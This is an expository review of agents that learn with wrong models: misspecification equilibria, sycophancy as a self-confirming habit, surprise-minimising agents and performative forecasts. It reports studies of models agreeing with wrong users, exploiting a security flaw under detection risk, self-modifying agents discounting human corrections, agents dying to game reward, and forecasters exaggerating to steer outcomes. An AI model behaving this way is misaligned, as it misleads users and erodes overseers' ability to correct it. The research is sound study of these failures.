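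The instructor's model cannot represent this. It treats each performance as the previous one plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the best-fitting estimates are that criticism improves the next performance by 0.80 and praise worsens it by 0.80. Seeing a thousand more students would only make the instructor surer of these estimates, which also give the instructor a reason to start criticising some above-average performances. A richer model would fix this by also estimating from the data how much of one performance carries over to the next. The instructor would then correctly learn that nothing carries over and that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

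Esponda and Pouzo use this kind of example to define an equilibrium for learners with wrong models. In the simplest version, a single agent takes action $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$. The true probability of outcome $y$ is $Q(y \mid x)$, and the agent's model with parameters $\theta$ gives it probability $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$. The misfit between the two is

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

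The strategy $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the best strategy under some belief that assigns probability only to the values of $\theta$ with the smallest misfit. The agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and the values of $\theta$ it believes possible fit the data its behaviour produces as well as any available to it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

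### Data the agent selects

The formula weights each action by how often the agent takes it. An action the agent never takes has no weight, so the agent can be wrong about that action's results forever, even if the truth is among its hypotheses. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everything the agent sees fits its beliefs, but some of its beliefs about actions it never takes are false.

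An agent that pursues a goal while it is still learning is especially likely to keep a wrong model, because it mostly takes actions that its current model predicts will achieve the goal. If its early experience is misleading, it can settle on a poor model and never collect the data that would correct it. Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley called this a "bad bootstrap" in 2020 and demonstrated it with simulated bacteria that had to learn how to find food. Purely goal-seeking agents were prone to settling on poor models, while those that sought only information learned accurate models but used their data less efficiently, because much of what they learned did not help them find food. Agents that combined the two aims avoided bad bootstraps and learned simpler models suited to the task.

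*Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) describes a similar error in an agent that learned to play a game. Without extra exploration in training, the agent mistook a bad move for a good one in a position that good players would never reach. The paper presents this single case as a plausible illustration and does not claim statistical significance.

Language-model agents that search for information select what they see. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten of them questions about invented people and events. In some trials the user also suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, and the chance that its searches turned up any evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern.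 Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened contrary evidence about as often as they did without the suggestion, but their accuracy fell by 15 and 21 points. Three other Claude models showed no detectable effect.

The GPT results may reflect how the search tool worked rather than a preference for agreeable evidence. The tool matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name would tend to return documents that mentioned it. Either way, the contrary documents were still in the collection, and the agents failed to find or use them.

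### A habit that produces its own evidence

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses Esponda and Pouzo's framework to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The paper's simplest agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. Users approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of correction with probability $p_H$. The agent's model has only one parameter, $\theta$. It assumes users approve of agreement with probability $\theta$ and of correction with probability $1 - \theta$, so it cannot represent users who usually approve of both.

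If the agent agrees a fraction $\sigma$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta^{*} = \sigma\, p_S + (1-\sigma)(1-p_H)$$

and the agent prefers to agree whenever $\theta^{*}$ is above 0.5. Suppose that users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees gets $\theta^{*} = 0.6$. It predicts, correctly, that agreement wins approval 60% of the time, but it wrongly concludes that correction would win approval only 40% of the time, so it goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects gets $\theta^{*} = 0.2$, expects approval 80% of the time, and goes on correcting. Each habit produces the data that justify it, although correction is clearly better.

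Both a misspecified model and a lack of experience can keep an agent agreeing with users, but occasional experimentation fixes only the lack of experience. An agent with a separate parameter for each action could get stuck on agreement if it never tried anything else. If it corrected users 10% of the time, though, it would discover that correction has an 80% approval rate and switch. The one-parameter agent would not switch, because correcting users 10% of the time gives $\theta^{*} = 0.56$, which still favours agreement. It would have to correct them more than a quarter of the time before its model favoured correction. Xu and colleagues compare their agent with one that already knows both approval rates, so they attribute to misspecification some harm that inexperience alone could cause.

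In their model, correction is the only lasting behaviour if users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Either behaviour can last if both rates are above half, and neither can if both are below half. For example, if users approve of agreement 30% of the time and of correction 40% of the time, an agent that always agrees learns to expect correction to work 70% of the time. Once it always corrects, it learns to expect agreement to work 60% of the time, so it keeps switching between them.

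### Testing the theory on language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each round, a simulated user made a false statement, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct it. The model then received a score of 0 or 1, with probabilities set by the researchers. They told the model to maximise its score and let it see its last ten choices and their results. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and they did ten runs for each of 100 combinations of $p_S$ and $p_H$.

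They plotted the results as phase diagrams, which show the prevailing behaviour at each combination. The diagrams broadly match the theory. Models almost always corrected the user when only correction was well rewarded, and nearly always agreed when only agreement was. When both were well rewarded, the outcome varied widely from run to run. The models switched back and forth most often when neither was well rewarded.

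This supports the theory less than it appears to, because a simple rule of repeating any choice that scored 1 and switching after any that scored 0 would produce much the same map without a model of users. The theory's distinctive claim is about what the models predict for the choice they pass over, which the experiment did not measure. The weights also stayed fixed, so the models could learn only from ten rounds of history. The results therefore show how models respond to recent feedback in a prompt, but not how training on human approval produces sycophancy.

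The second experiment was about deception. Honest reporting earned 10 points. Exploiting a security flaw earned 100 points if it went unnoticed and lost 100 if it was detected, so exploitation was the better choice only if the risk of detection was below 45%. In theory, an agent that cannot believe the risk is above 10% will exploit the flaw regardless of what happens. If the true risk is 80%, its best-fitting estimate is 10%, so it expects to gain 80 points per attempt but loses 60 on average.

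Models given an overconfident prompt kept exploiting the flaw, even when security caught them every time. But the prompt said the risk was below 10% and "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so the instructions partly determined the result. Models given a cautious prompt almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk, but that prompt told them safety was their highest priority. Models given a less restrictive prompt estimated the risk from experience, within a range of 10% to 60%. They exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, though many did not stop completely once it passed 45%.

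### When the world changes too

Xu and colleagues fixed the approval rates in their experiments in advance, so no model could have made its users fonder of agreement. Xiao and Yu's experiment also used fixed documents. In the formula for misfit, an agent that avoids evidence changes $\sigma$, the mix of actions, but not the outcome probabilities $Q$, while an agent that reshapes its world changes $Q$. One way to tell them apart is to have the agent take the neglected action for long enough to see its usual results. If its model turns out to be wrong, the agent was avoiding evidence, but if the model now holds where it once would have failed, the world has changed.

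Esponda and Pouzo's framework also covers cases in which other people respond to the agent. In one of their examples, only inflation that the public did not expect lowers unemployment, but the government believes that any inflation does. Suppose that unemployment averages 5% when the public forecasts inflation correctly, and that each point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point. If the government gives equal weight to keeping inflation and unemployment low, it will settle on inflation of 2.5%. The public comes to expect this, so unemployment stays at 5% despite the inflation.

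The government's data still fit its model perfectly. Inflation varies a little by chance, and whenever it is unexpectedly high, unemployment falls. The model therefore predicts unemployment of 6.25% at zero inflation. If the government tested this by cutting inflation to zero without warning, unemployment would rise to 6.25%, because the public would still be expecting 2.5% inflation. To see that unemployment can also be 5% at zero inflation, the government would have to keep inflation there long enough for the public's forecasts to adjust. Unlike the diner, the government has not been avoiding evidence, but its policy has changed what people expect, and those expectations keep its wrong model's predictions accurate.

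Avoidance and influence can also work together. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* describes an optimist who learns more from good outcomes than from bad ones and therefore engages more with the world, which can make good outcomes more likely. The account is theoretical and presents no new data.

### Rewarding information

The usual remedy for an agent that selects its own evidence is to make information part of its objective. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study agents that choose the action $x$ with the highest value of

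$$\beta\, I(s;(x,y)) - \mathbb{E}\left[h(y)\right]$$

The first term is the expected information gain about the unknown state $s$, multiplied by a curiosity coefficient $\beta$. The second is the expected loss from the outcome $y$. If $\beta$ is too small, the agent keeps choosing actions that have low expected loss but give it no information about $s$.

Li and colleagues prove that enough curiosity leads such an agent to the truth. At every step, there must be at least one action whose information, multiplied by $\beta$, is worth its expected cost. Let $H_0$ be the agent's initial uncertainty, $A$ a measure of how well the outcomes separate the truth from other hypotheses, and $\bar\beta$ the highest curiosity it uses. Over the first $T$ steps, the average probability that the agent gives to false hypotheses is then at most

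$$\frac{\bar\beta\, H_0}{A\,T}$$

which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. In a small simulation, the agent's errors shrank reliably only when curiosity was high enough, and learning stalled when the outcomes did not separate the hypotheses. Too much curiosity also had a cost. In a task that involved locating sources of pollution, the estimates got worse when $\beta$ was too high, because the agent explored unnecessarily.

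The proof assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, and Li and colleagues warn that performance can degrade if it is not. Curiosity could therefore help an agent recover from a bad bootstrap, but it would not teach the instructor about independent performances. An agent may also find contrary evidence and fail to use it. When Xiao and Yu told their agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, Qwen3-Next opened such evidence more often and became 23 points more accurate. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate while opening hardly any more, and MiniMax M2.5 opened more but became 10.5 points less accurate.

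Exploration also has to be guided towards what the agent does not yet understand. *OPINE-World* (2026) tests an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Without this guidance, the agent repeated similar moves in some games and never discovered a mechanic it needed to finish a level. Random exploration was not enough to fix this, and it often hindered the agent once it knew enough to plan.

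Occasional random trials can also mislead an agent, as the government's surprise cut in inflation did, because their results may not hold once the action becomes routine and other people can predict it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but an applicant who has a policy of stealing will seem untrustworthy and lose the job.

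### Keeping a system correctable

Xu and colleagues propose deliberately making some beliefs impossible to correct. Their agents would be unable to represent a low risk of detection, so deception would never seem worthwhile. This might be acceptable for an action that an agent should never take. But the designers have to choose the right error in advance, because no later evidence can correct it.

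Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, take nearly the opposite view. They discuss self-modifying agents, which can change how they learn as well as what they have learned. They call such an agent teachable if it can still absorb corrections after any series of changes to itself that its safeguards allow. An agent could lose this ability without being hostile to its overseers. Suppose it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and corrections tend to lower its reward. If it edits its learning rule to give corrections less and less weight, it will still perform well and process every correction, but the corrections will have almost no effect.

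Wang and colleagues propose measuring and protecting a system's ability to learn from correction. An auditor could give the system a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including on cases outside the batch. A "learnability floor" would block any self-modification that pushed this response below a set level, even if the change improved performance. Designers could also reserve part of the system's capacity for corrective training, so ordinary training couldn't use it up. These safeguards work only if the agent can't edit them, so Wang and colleagues suggest external approval or hardware limits, though they acknowledge that every option has weaknesses.

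Their evidence is a small experiment on a synthetic classification task. They stopped training some systems at a set limit and trained others well past it. Accuracy on familiar data was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both groups the same corrections and tested them on related cases that the corrections had not covered. Accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points in the systems that had stopped at the limit and by 0.44 points in the others. Wang and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, but 0.06 points is much smaller than the reported spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points within each group. None of these systems modified itself, so the experiment tests the effect of longer training rather than the danger that the proposals address.

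## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for predictable surroundings

An agent whose model learns from every observation can still have a reason to reshape its surroundings if its reward depends on how well the model fits them. In *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) describe an agent rewarded only for this fit. Most earlier work on agents without a task had rewarded them for finding novelty. Berseth and colleagues argued that the real world already supplies plenty of novelty through weather, accidents and other agents, so keeping things steady is often the harder problem.

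### A reward for familiar states

The agent keeps a density, a simple probability distribution fitted to the states it has met since the current episode began. Each step of an episode goes as follows:

1. The policy picks an action, given the current state $s_t$, the density's parameters $\theta_t$ and the number of steps so far, $t$.
2. The environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$.
3. The agent receives the reward $r_t = \log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$, which is highest when the new state is one the density makes likely.
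4. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the density to the whole record.

After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. In Tetris, the density records, for each square, the fraction of boards so far on which that square was filled. If a square was filled on one board in ten, leaving it empty adds $\log 0.9$, or −0.11, to the reward, and filling it adds −2.30.

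Each action affects both the next state and the density used to score later states. Berseth and colleagues picture a robot that can stand outside in changeable weather or build a shelter. Suppose it has observed sun, rain and snow three times each and the inside of the shelter once. Its next observation would have a surprise of 1.20 outside or 2.30 inside. But each step inside makes the inside more familiar, and the fourth in a row has a surprise of 1.18. If the weather keeps rotating among the three, the total surprise over five steps is 7.6 inside and 6.3 outside. Over ten steps it is 11.4 inside and 12.5 outside, so an agent that plans far enough ahead goes inside.

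The policy needs $\theta_t$ and $t$ as inputs to learn this, because the same state earns a different reward depending on what has already been recorded. The state alone cannot explain those changes in reward. Once the density is included in the input, the reward and the next density both follow fixed rules, and standard learning methods apply.

### Tetris, a cliff and a haunted house

The Tetris board was small, 4 squares wide and 10 high. After 3,000 epochs of training without any task reward, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, performing as well as an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Pieces keep falling, so the agent can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse.

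Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot at the edge of a cliff, on a treadmill moving backwards, and on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. Across 12 training runs with different random seeds, the surprise-minimising robot fell less often in all three settings, and the novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff.

In the haunted house, enemies chase the agent through a map with a safe room at the far end. The doors on the way are in different places each time, so looking for them brings more surprise at first. The trained agent looked for them anyway, which led to much less surprise later, as in the shelter example. With only the reward for low surprise, the agent never explored far enough to discover the room, so Berseth and colleagues had to add a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been.

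The agents also found that they could avoid surprise more easily by losing. In the shooting game Doom, they died as soon as possible to return to the familiar starting scene, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they could end the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower. The researchers prevented this by continuing the episode after each lost game, so the agents' near-perfect play depended partly on that rule.

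### A board chosen in advance

In another test, Berseth and colleagues put a box or checkerboard pattern into the agent's record before play began. That pattern therefore had a high probability under the density before the agent had placed any pieces, and the agent built boards that resembled it without being shown which moves to make. Its initial model described a board that did not yet exist, and the reward for a good fit led the agent to build it. The evidence is a few example boards, so it is unclear how reliably the method works.

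The density still updated throughout. If the record starts with 100 copies of the chosen board, those copies make up half of it after 100 steps and a third after 200. The target stays in place if the agent keeps producing boards like the chosen one, and otherwise drifts towards the boards it does produce. Like a more precise prior in the heating example, a larger number of copies gives the agent more time to change the board before the model shifts away from the chosen one.

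Kaiser and Hamann (2019), in *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise*, used a related reward for simulated swarms of 100 robots. Each robot had one small neural network that chose its actions and another that predicted what its sensors would detect next. An evolutionary algorithm favoured pairs of networks whose predictions were accurate. The robots gathered into easily predicted patterns and reassembled them after damage. The researchers also steered the swarm towards desired structures by setting sensor predictions in advance, so that only the robots' behaviour could adapt to make those predictions accurate.

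In the ordinary version, both networks evolve together. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), who extended the method to real robots, say in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* that it is generally difficult to tell whether the behaviour has adapted to the predictions or the predictions to the behaviour. High accuracy doesn't show which one adapted, just as it didn't for the recommender that narrowed its users' tastes.

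The surroundings that such a reward makes more predictable can include people. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, added the SMiRL reward to a program that sets hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers. Surprise is lower when the workers use electricity the same way every day. With a weight of 0.12 on the surprise term, the program reached its best energy cost in about half the training time, and the workers' usage became steadier. With weights of 0.25 or more, it did worse than a program without the term.

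The program achieved this by concentrating electricity use just outside the expensive hours, because the simulated workers reliably shifted their use when prices rose. Arnold and colleagues note that such large peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings had them. They attribute the peaks to a penalty missing from the energy reward rather than to the surprise term.

### The dark-room problem

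The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, concludes that perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise. Staying in a dark, quiet room would seem to be the easiest way to avoid surprise, but people and animals don't do this.

For a SMiRL agent, the problem is a practical one, and how serious it is depends on the environment. Berseth and colleagues measured the entropy of the states that agents visited, which is their average surprise and so a measure of how varied they are. They compared SMiRL and a novelty-seeking agent with an agent that pressed buttons at random. These are some of the differences from random play:

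| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

In Tetris, seeking novelty adds little to the disorder that random play already produces, but a skilled player can remove a lot of it. In Berzerk, little happens unless the agent causes it, so seeking novelty can add a lot of disorder. Random play there is already almost as calm as SMiRL can make it, and avoiding surprise takes little skill. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do well where the sum is strongly negative and poorly in most Atari games.

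The sum is a rough guide. In Gravitar, SMiRL removed more than twice as much entropy as it did in Tetris, and the sum is positive only because the novelty-seeking agent added more entropy than SMiRL removed. In River Raid, SMiRL failed at its objective, and its states were more varied than those of random play.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, tested SMiRL directly by running it 15 times in a maze where nothing moves except the agent. Even at its best point in training, the agent reached the exit in about 1% of attempts. Standing still already produced no surprise, so the agent had no incentive to look for the exit.

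### Reasons to leave the room

Defenders of active inference usually reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the plain entropy of an agent's states, $H[S]$, from their entropy given a particular model, $H[S \mid m]$. People's models include expectations from evolution and experience, such as being fed and hydrated, so most people would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. Bruineberg and colleagues remark that a bat might not be surprised.

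This reply works only if time in the dark room cannot change the agent's expectations. SMiRL's density normally comes entirely from the current episode, so an agent that has sat in the dark long enough expects darkness. Furutanpey and Dustdar likewise point out that the reply does not apply to an agent without built-in preferences. If no amount of darkness can change an agent's expectation of a varied life, that expectation is a prior preference, so this reply also explains the behaviour by a goal.

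Some say instead that agents leave dark rooms because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be "optimistic" in the same sense, since it too would expect to end up in its usual states.

Recent work on homeostatic agents explicitly rewards them for keeping internal variables near set levels. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the reward equals the reduction in distance between the agent's internal state and a set point. If the set point for energy is 100 and a meal raises the agent's energy from 60 to 80, the reward is 20. This agent would do badly in a dark room without food, because its energy would keep falling. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of such models, presents them as an explanation of where rewards come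 from, which reinforcement learning usually leaves to the designer. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes similar variables for machines, such as available energy, heat and motor strain, and subtracts a penalty from the task reward when they leave their preferred ranges.

A built-in goal can also lead an agent into a dark room, a rewarding state that it never has to leave. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical laundry robot that earns reward by cleaning dirty clothes and starts soiling clean ones so that it can keep washing. The robot changes its surroundings to stay in that state, though it isn't trying to avoid surprise.

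Another reply is to reward the agent for information. This differs from rewarding surprise. Suppose one screen shows the result of a fair coin toss every second, and another shows tosses of a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with the agent unsure which. The next toss has an expected surprise of 0.69 on both screens. The agent can learn nothing from the fair coin, but the first toss of the biased coin has an expected information gain of 0.37, because only 0.33 of its surprise would remain if the agent knew the bias. In symbols, with $\omega$ for the unknown facts about the environment, the gain from the next state $S'$ is

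$$I(\omega; S') = H(S') - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(S' \mid \omega)\right]$$

An agent rewarded for surprise itself may never stop watching a display of fair coin flips, because the flips keep earning it reward even after it understands that they are random. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that some common rewards for exploration have this flaw, and that looking further ahead does not fix it.

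Furutanpey and Dustdar built an agent that seeks information and, once it has little left to learn, prefers actions with less random results. Its success rate in the maze peaked at 79%. In a second environment, it caught 3.5 randomly moving butterflies per episode, compared with 2.7 for SMiRL and 2.3 for random movement. An older novelty-seeking method reached the maze's exit every time at its peak and caught 3.3 butterflies per episode, so the experiment doesn't show that this particular reward is needed to do well.

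The new agent's success in the maze also fell to 4% by the end of training, because it had learned the maze and had no other reason to go to the exit. Information gain can therefore get an agent out of a dark room only while there is something left to learn outside. Success also collapsed for every other agent without a task reward, while an agent rewarded for reaching the exit kept succeeding in 14 of 15 runs.

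Rewarding variety for its own sake has a different weakness. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, discusses agents that try to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. These agents avoid dying in simulations because the programmers represent death as a state in which nothing ever changes. But a real body decays into disorder, which has higher entropy, so Kiefer argues that death should attract these agents unless something else makes them preserve themselves. SMiRL's Doom player had the opposite problem because dying returned it to a familiar scene.

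A third reply is to give agents more expressive world models, as Hafner and colleagues recommend. This removes a reason to avoid complicated surroundings but doesn't give agents a reason to seek them out. A model that can predict a busy street can also predict a dark room, and the room will usually still be less surprising. Expressive models help only when the agent also gains from variety, as it does under Hafner and colleagues' divergence objective.

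### When a lower error favours the wrong action

SMiRL scores states the agent has reached. Many newer agents instead use a world model to compare actions before taking them, but a small prediction error does not guarantee good choices. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies latent world models. These models turn each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and predict the next code instead of the next image. The agent plans by searching for the series of actions whose predicted final code is closest to the code of a goal image.

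These models can reduce their prediction error to zero by giving every image the same code, but the codes then carry no information about the images. Designers add a second training term to prevent this. Planning with models trained without this term moved a simulated robot arm to a target position 11% of the time, compared with 14% for random action. An agent with such a model has changed what it counts as an observation, without learning about the world or changing it.

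Models with this safeguard still had a subtler fault. Wang and colleagues took recorded steps, each with a starting code $z$, an action $a$ and the code $z'$ that followed. They kept $z$ and $z'$ fixed and changed the action slightly in the direction that reduced the model's error,

$$E(a) = \lVert P(z,a) - z' \rVert^2$$

where $P$ is the model's prediction. They often found a nearby action with a lower error than the one that had really led to $z'$. When they ran these alternatives in the simulator from the same starting point, the results were on average some distance from the recorded outcome. An agent that treated that outcome as its goal would therefore prefer an action that missed it over one known to reach it.

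Some of this is expected from any imperfect model, since a small change to the action can usually reduce whatever error remains. The effect on planning is better evidence that the fault matters. Wang and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when the altered actions have a lower average error than the real ones. In a task that required moving between two rooms without touching the walls, success rose from 82% to 96%, and from 26% to 67% when the agent had to commit to a whole plan at the start. Gains on other tasks were smaller, such as from 66% to 71% for the robot arm, and some were no larger than the variation between repeated planning runs. All the tasks were simulated.

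The penalty makes an agent better at bringing about the outcome it has chosen, whether or not anyone else wants that outcome. Wang and colleagues also ran the misleading actions in the simulator and trained the model on the actual results, which improved later planning more than the same number of random variations did.

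## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can change its own outcome if people hear it and act on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the 1954 reply from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 1 must come true after publication. This proves that a correct public forecast exists, but not that a forecaster would find it or want to publish it.

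### Performative risk, stability and optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and founded the field of the same name. A prediction is performative when publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

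Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

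$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Testing for stability means comparing every candidate model on the same data, while testing for optimality means scoring each candidate on the data it would produce. Engineers can check for stability by retraining on fresh data, since retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. They can't check for optimality this way, because data gathered under one model don't show what data another would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

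### A concert that may sell out

Suppose a website publishes a probability $p$ that a concert will sell out, and fans hurry to buy tickets if they expect a sellout. The concert then sells out with probability $0.1 + 0.8p$. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, since $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the fact that expected squared error is the sum of two parts. One is the squared bias, which measures how wrong the forecast is. The other is the variance, which measures how unpredictable the event is. For the concert, they come to:

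| Forecast | Actual probability | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The honest forecast scores worst. Forecasts of 0 and 1 score best, even though both are false. Their scores are equal, although one forecast fills the hall and the other empties it.

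Now suppose the website starts with a forecast of 0.2 and retrains after each season. In the first season 26% of concerts sell out, so it raises its forecast to 0.26. In the next season 30.8% sell out, and the forecast rises to 0.308. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5. Every new version fits the latest data better than the previous one. Yet the expected error after release climbs from 0.196 to 0.215 and eventually to 0.25, because forecasts near 0.5 make sales harder to predict.

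### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

A new model can lower the first term through learning, by fitting present conditions better, and the second through steering, by changing the data so that they are easier to predict.

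When the website moves from 0.2 to 0.26, learning reduces its error by about 0.004, but the shift in ticket sales adds 0.023. When it moves from 0.5 to 1, its error on the existing data rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but the shift in sales then reduces the error by 0.40. All of the improvement in the second case comes from changing the data, as it did when the recommender narrowed its users' tastes.

### When retraining settles down

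Perdomo and colleagues prove a condition under which repeated retraining converges. Let $\varepsilon$ be the furthest that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Let $\gamma$ measure how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round leaves at most a fraction $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of the remaining distance. For the concert, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, so the fraction is 0.8.

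Retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and 1 if it is lower, much as a forecast of heavy traffic can empty a road. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

They also prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound is small when a model has little influence on the data. For the concert, the bound is 0.8, most of the range from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.5. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so that standard methods can find the optimum. The concert does not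 meet those conditions, because its risk curve is a hill with the honest forecast at the top.

Most work in the field is still about stability. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that finding optimal models requires much stricter conditions than finding stable ones. This may be good for safety, because an optimal model makes full use of its ability to steer the outcomes it predicts.

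### Why proper scoring rules reward false reports

A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Squared error and the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome are both strictly proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) allow the forecast to affect the outcome. They assume the forecaster knows how each possible forecast would change the probabilities, and they call a forecast honest if it matches the probabilities that result from publishing it.

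They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one report is honest but another scores better. These situations are the norm. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a smooth enough family, then with probability 1 no report other than certainty is both honest and optimal. This is because a very small departure from honesty barely reduces accuracy, while the resulting shift in the outcome usually changes the score by more. The forecaster gains by exaggerating in whichever direction makes the event more predictable.

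A weaker influence leads to a smaller lie. Suppose the concert sells out with probability $0.5 + 0.2p$. The honest forecast is 62.5%, but the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 66.7%, after which the concert sells out 63.3% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues' upper bound on the gap is exact in this case. For two outcomes and squared error, it is

$$|p - f(p)| \le L_f\,\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

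where $f(p)$ is the probability after publication and $L_f$ is the most that it can move per unit of change in $p$. Here that is $0.2 \times 0.167$, or 3.3 percentage points.

The gap can be much larger. If $L_f$ is 0.5 and the honest forecast is just above 50%, the best report is 100%, even though the event then happens only about 75% of the time. In the researchers' simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.10, on a scale where certainty in one outcome is 1.41 away from certainty in another. These were toy models with simple linear responses, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice.

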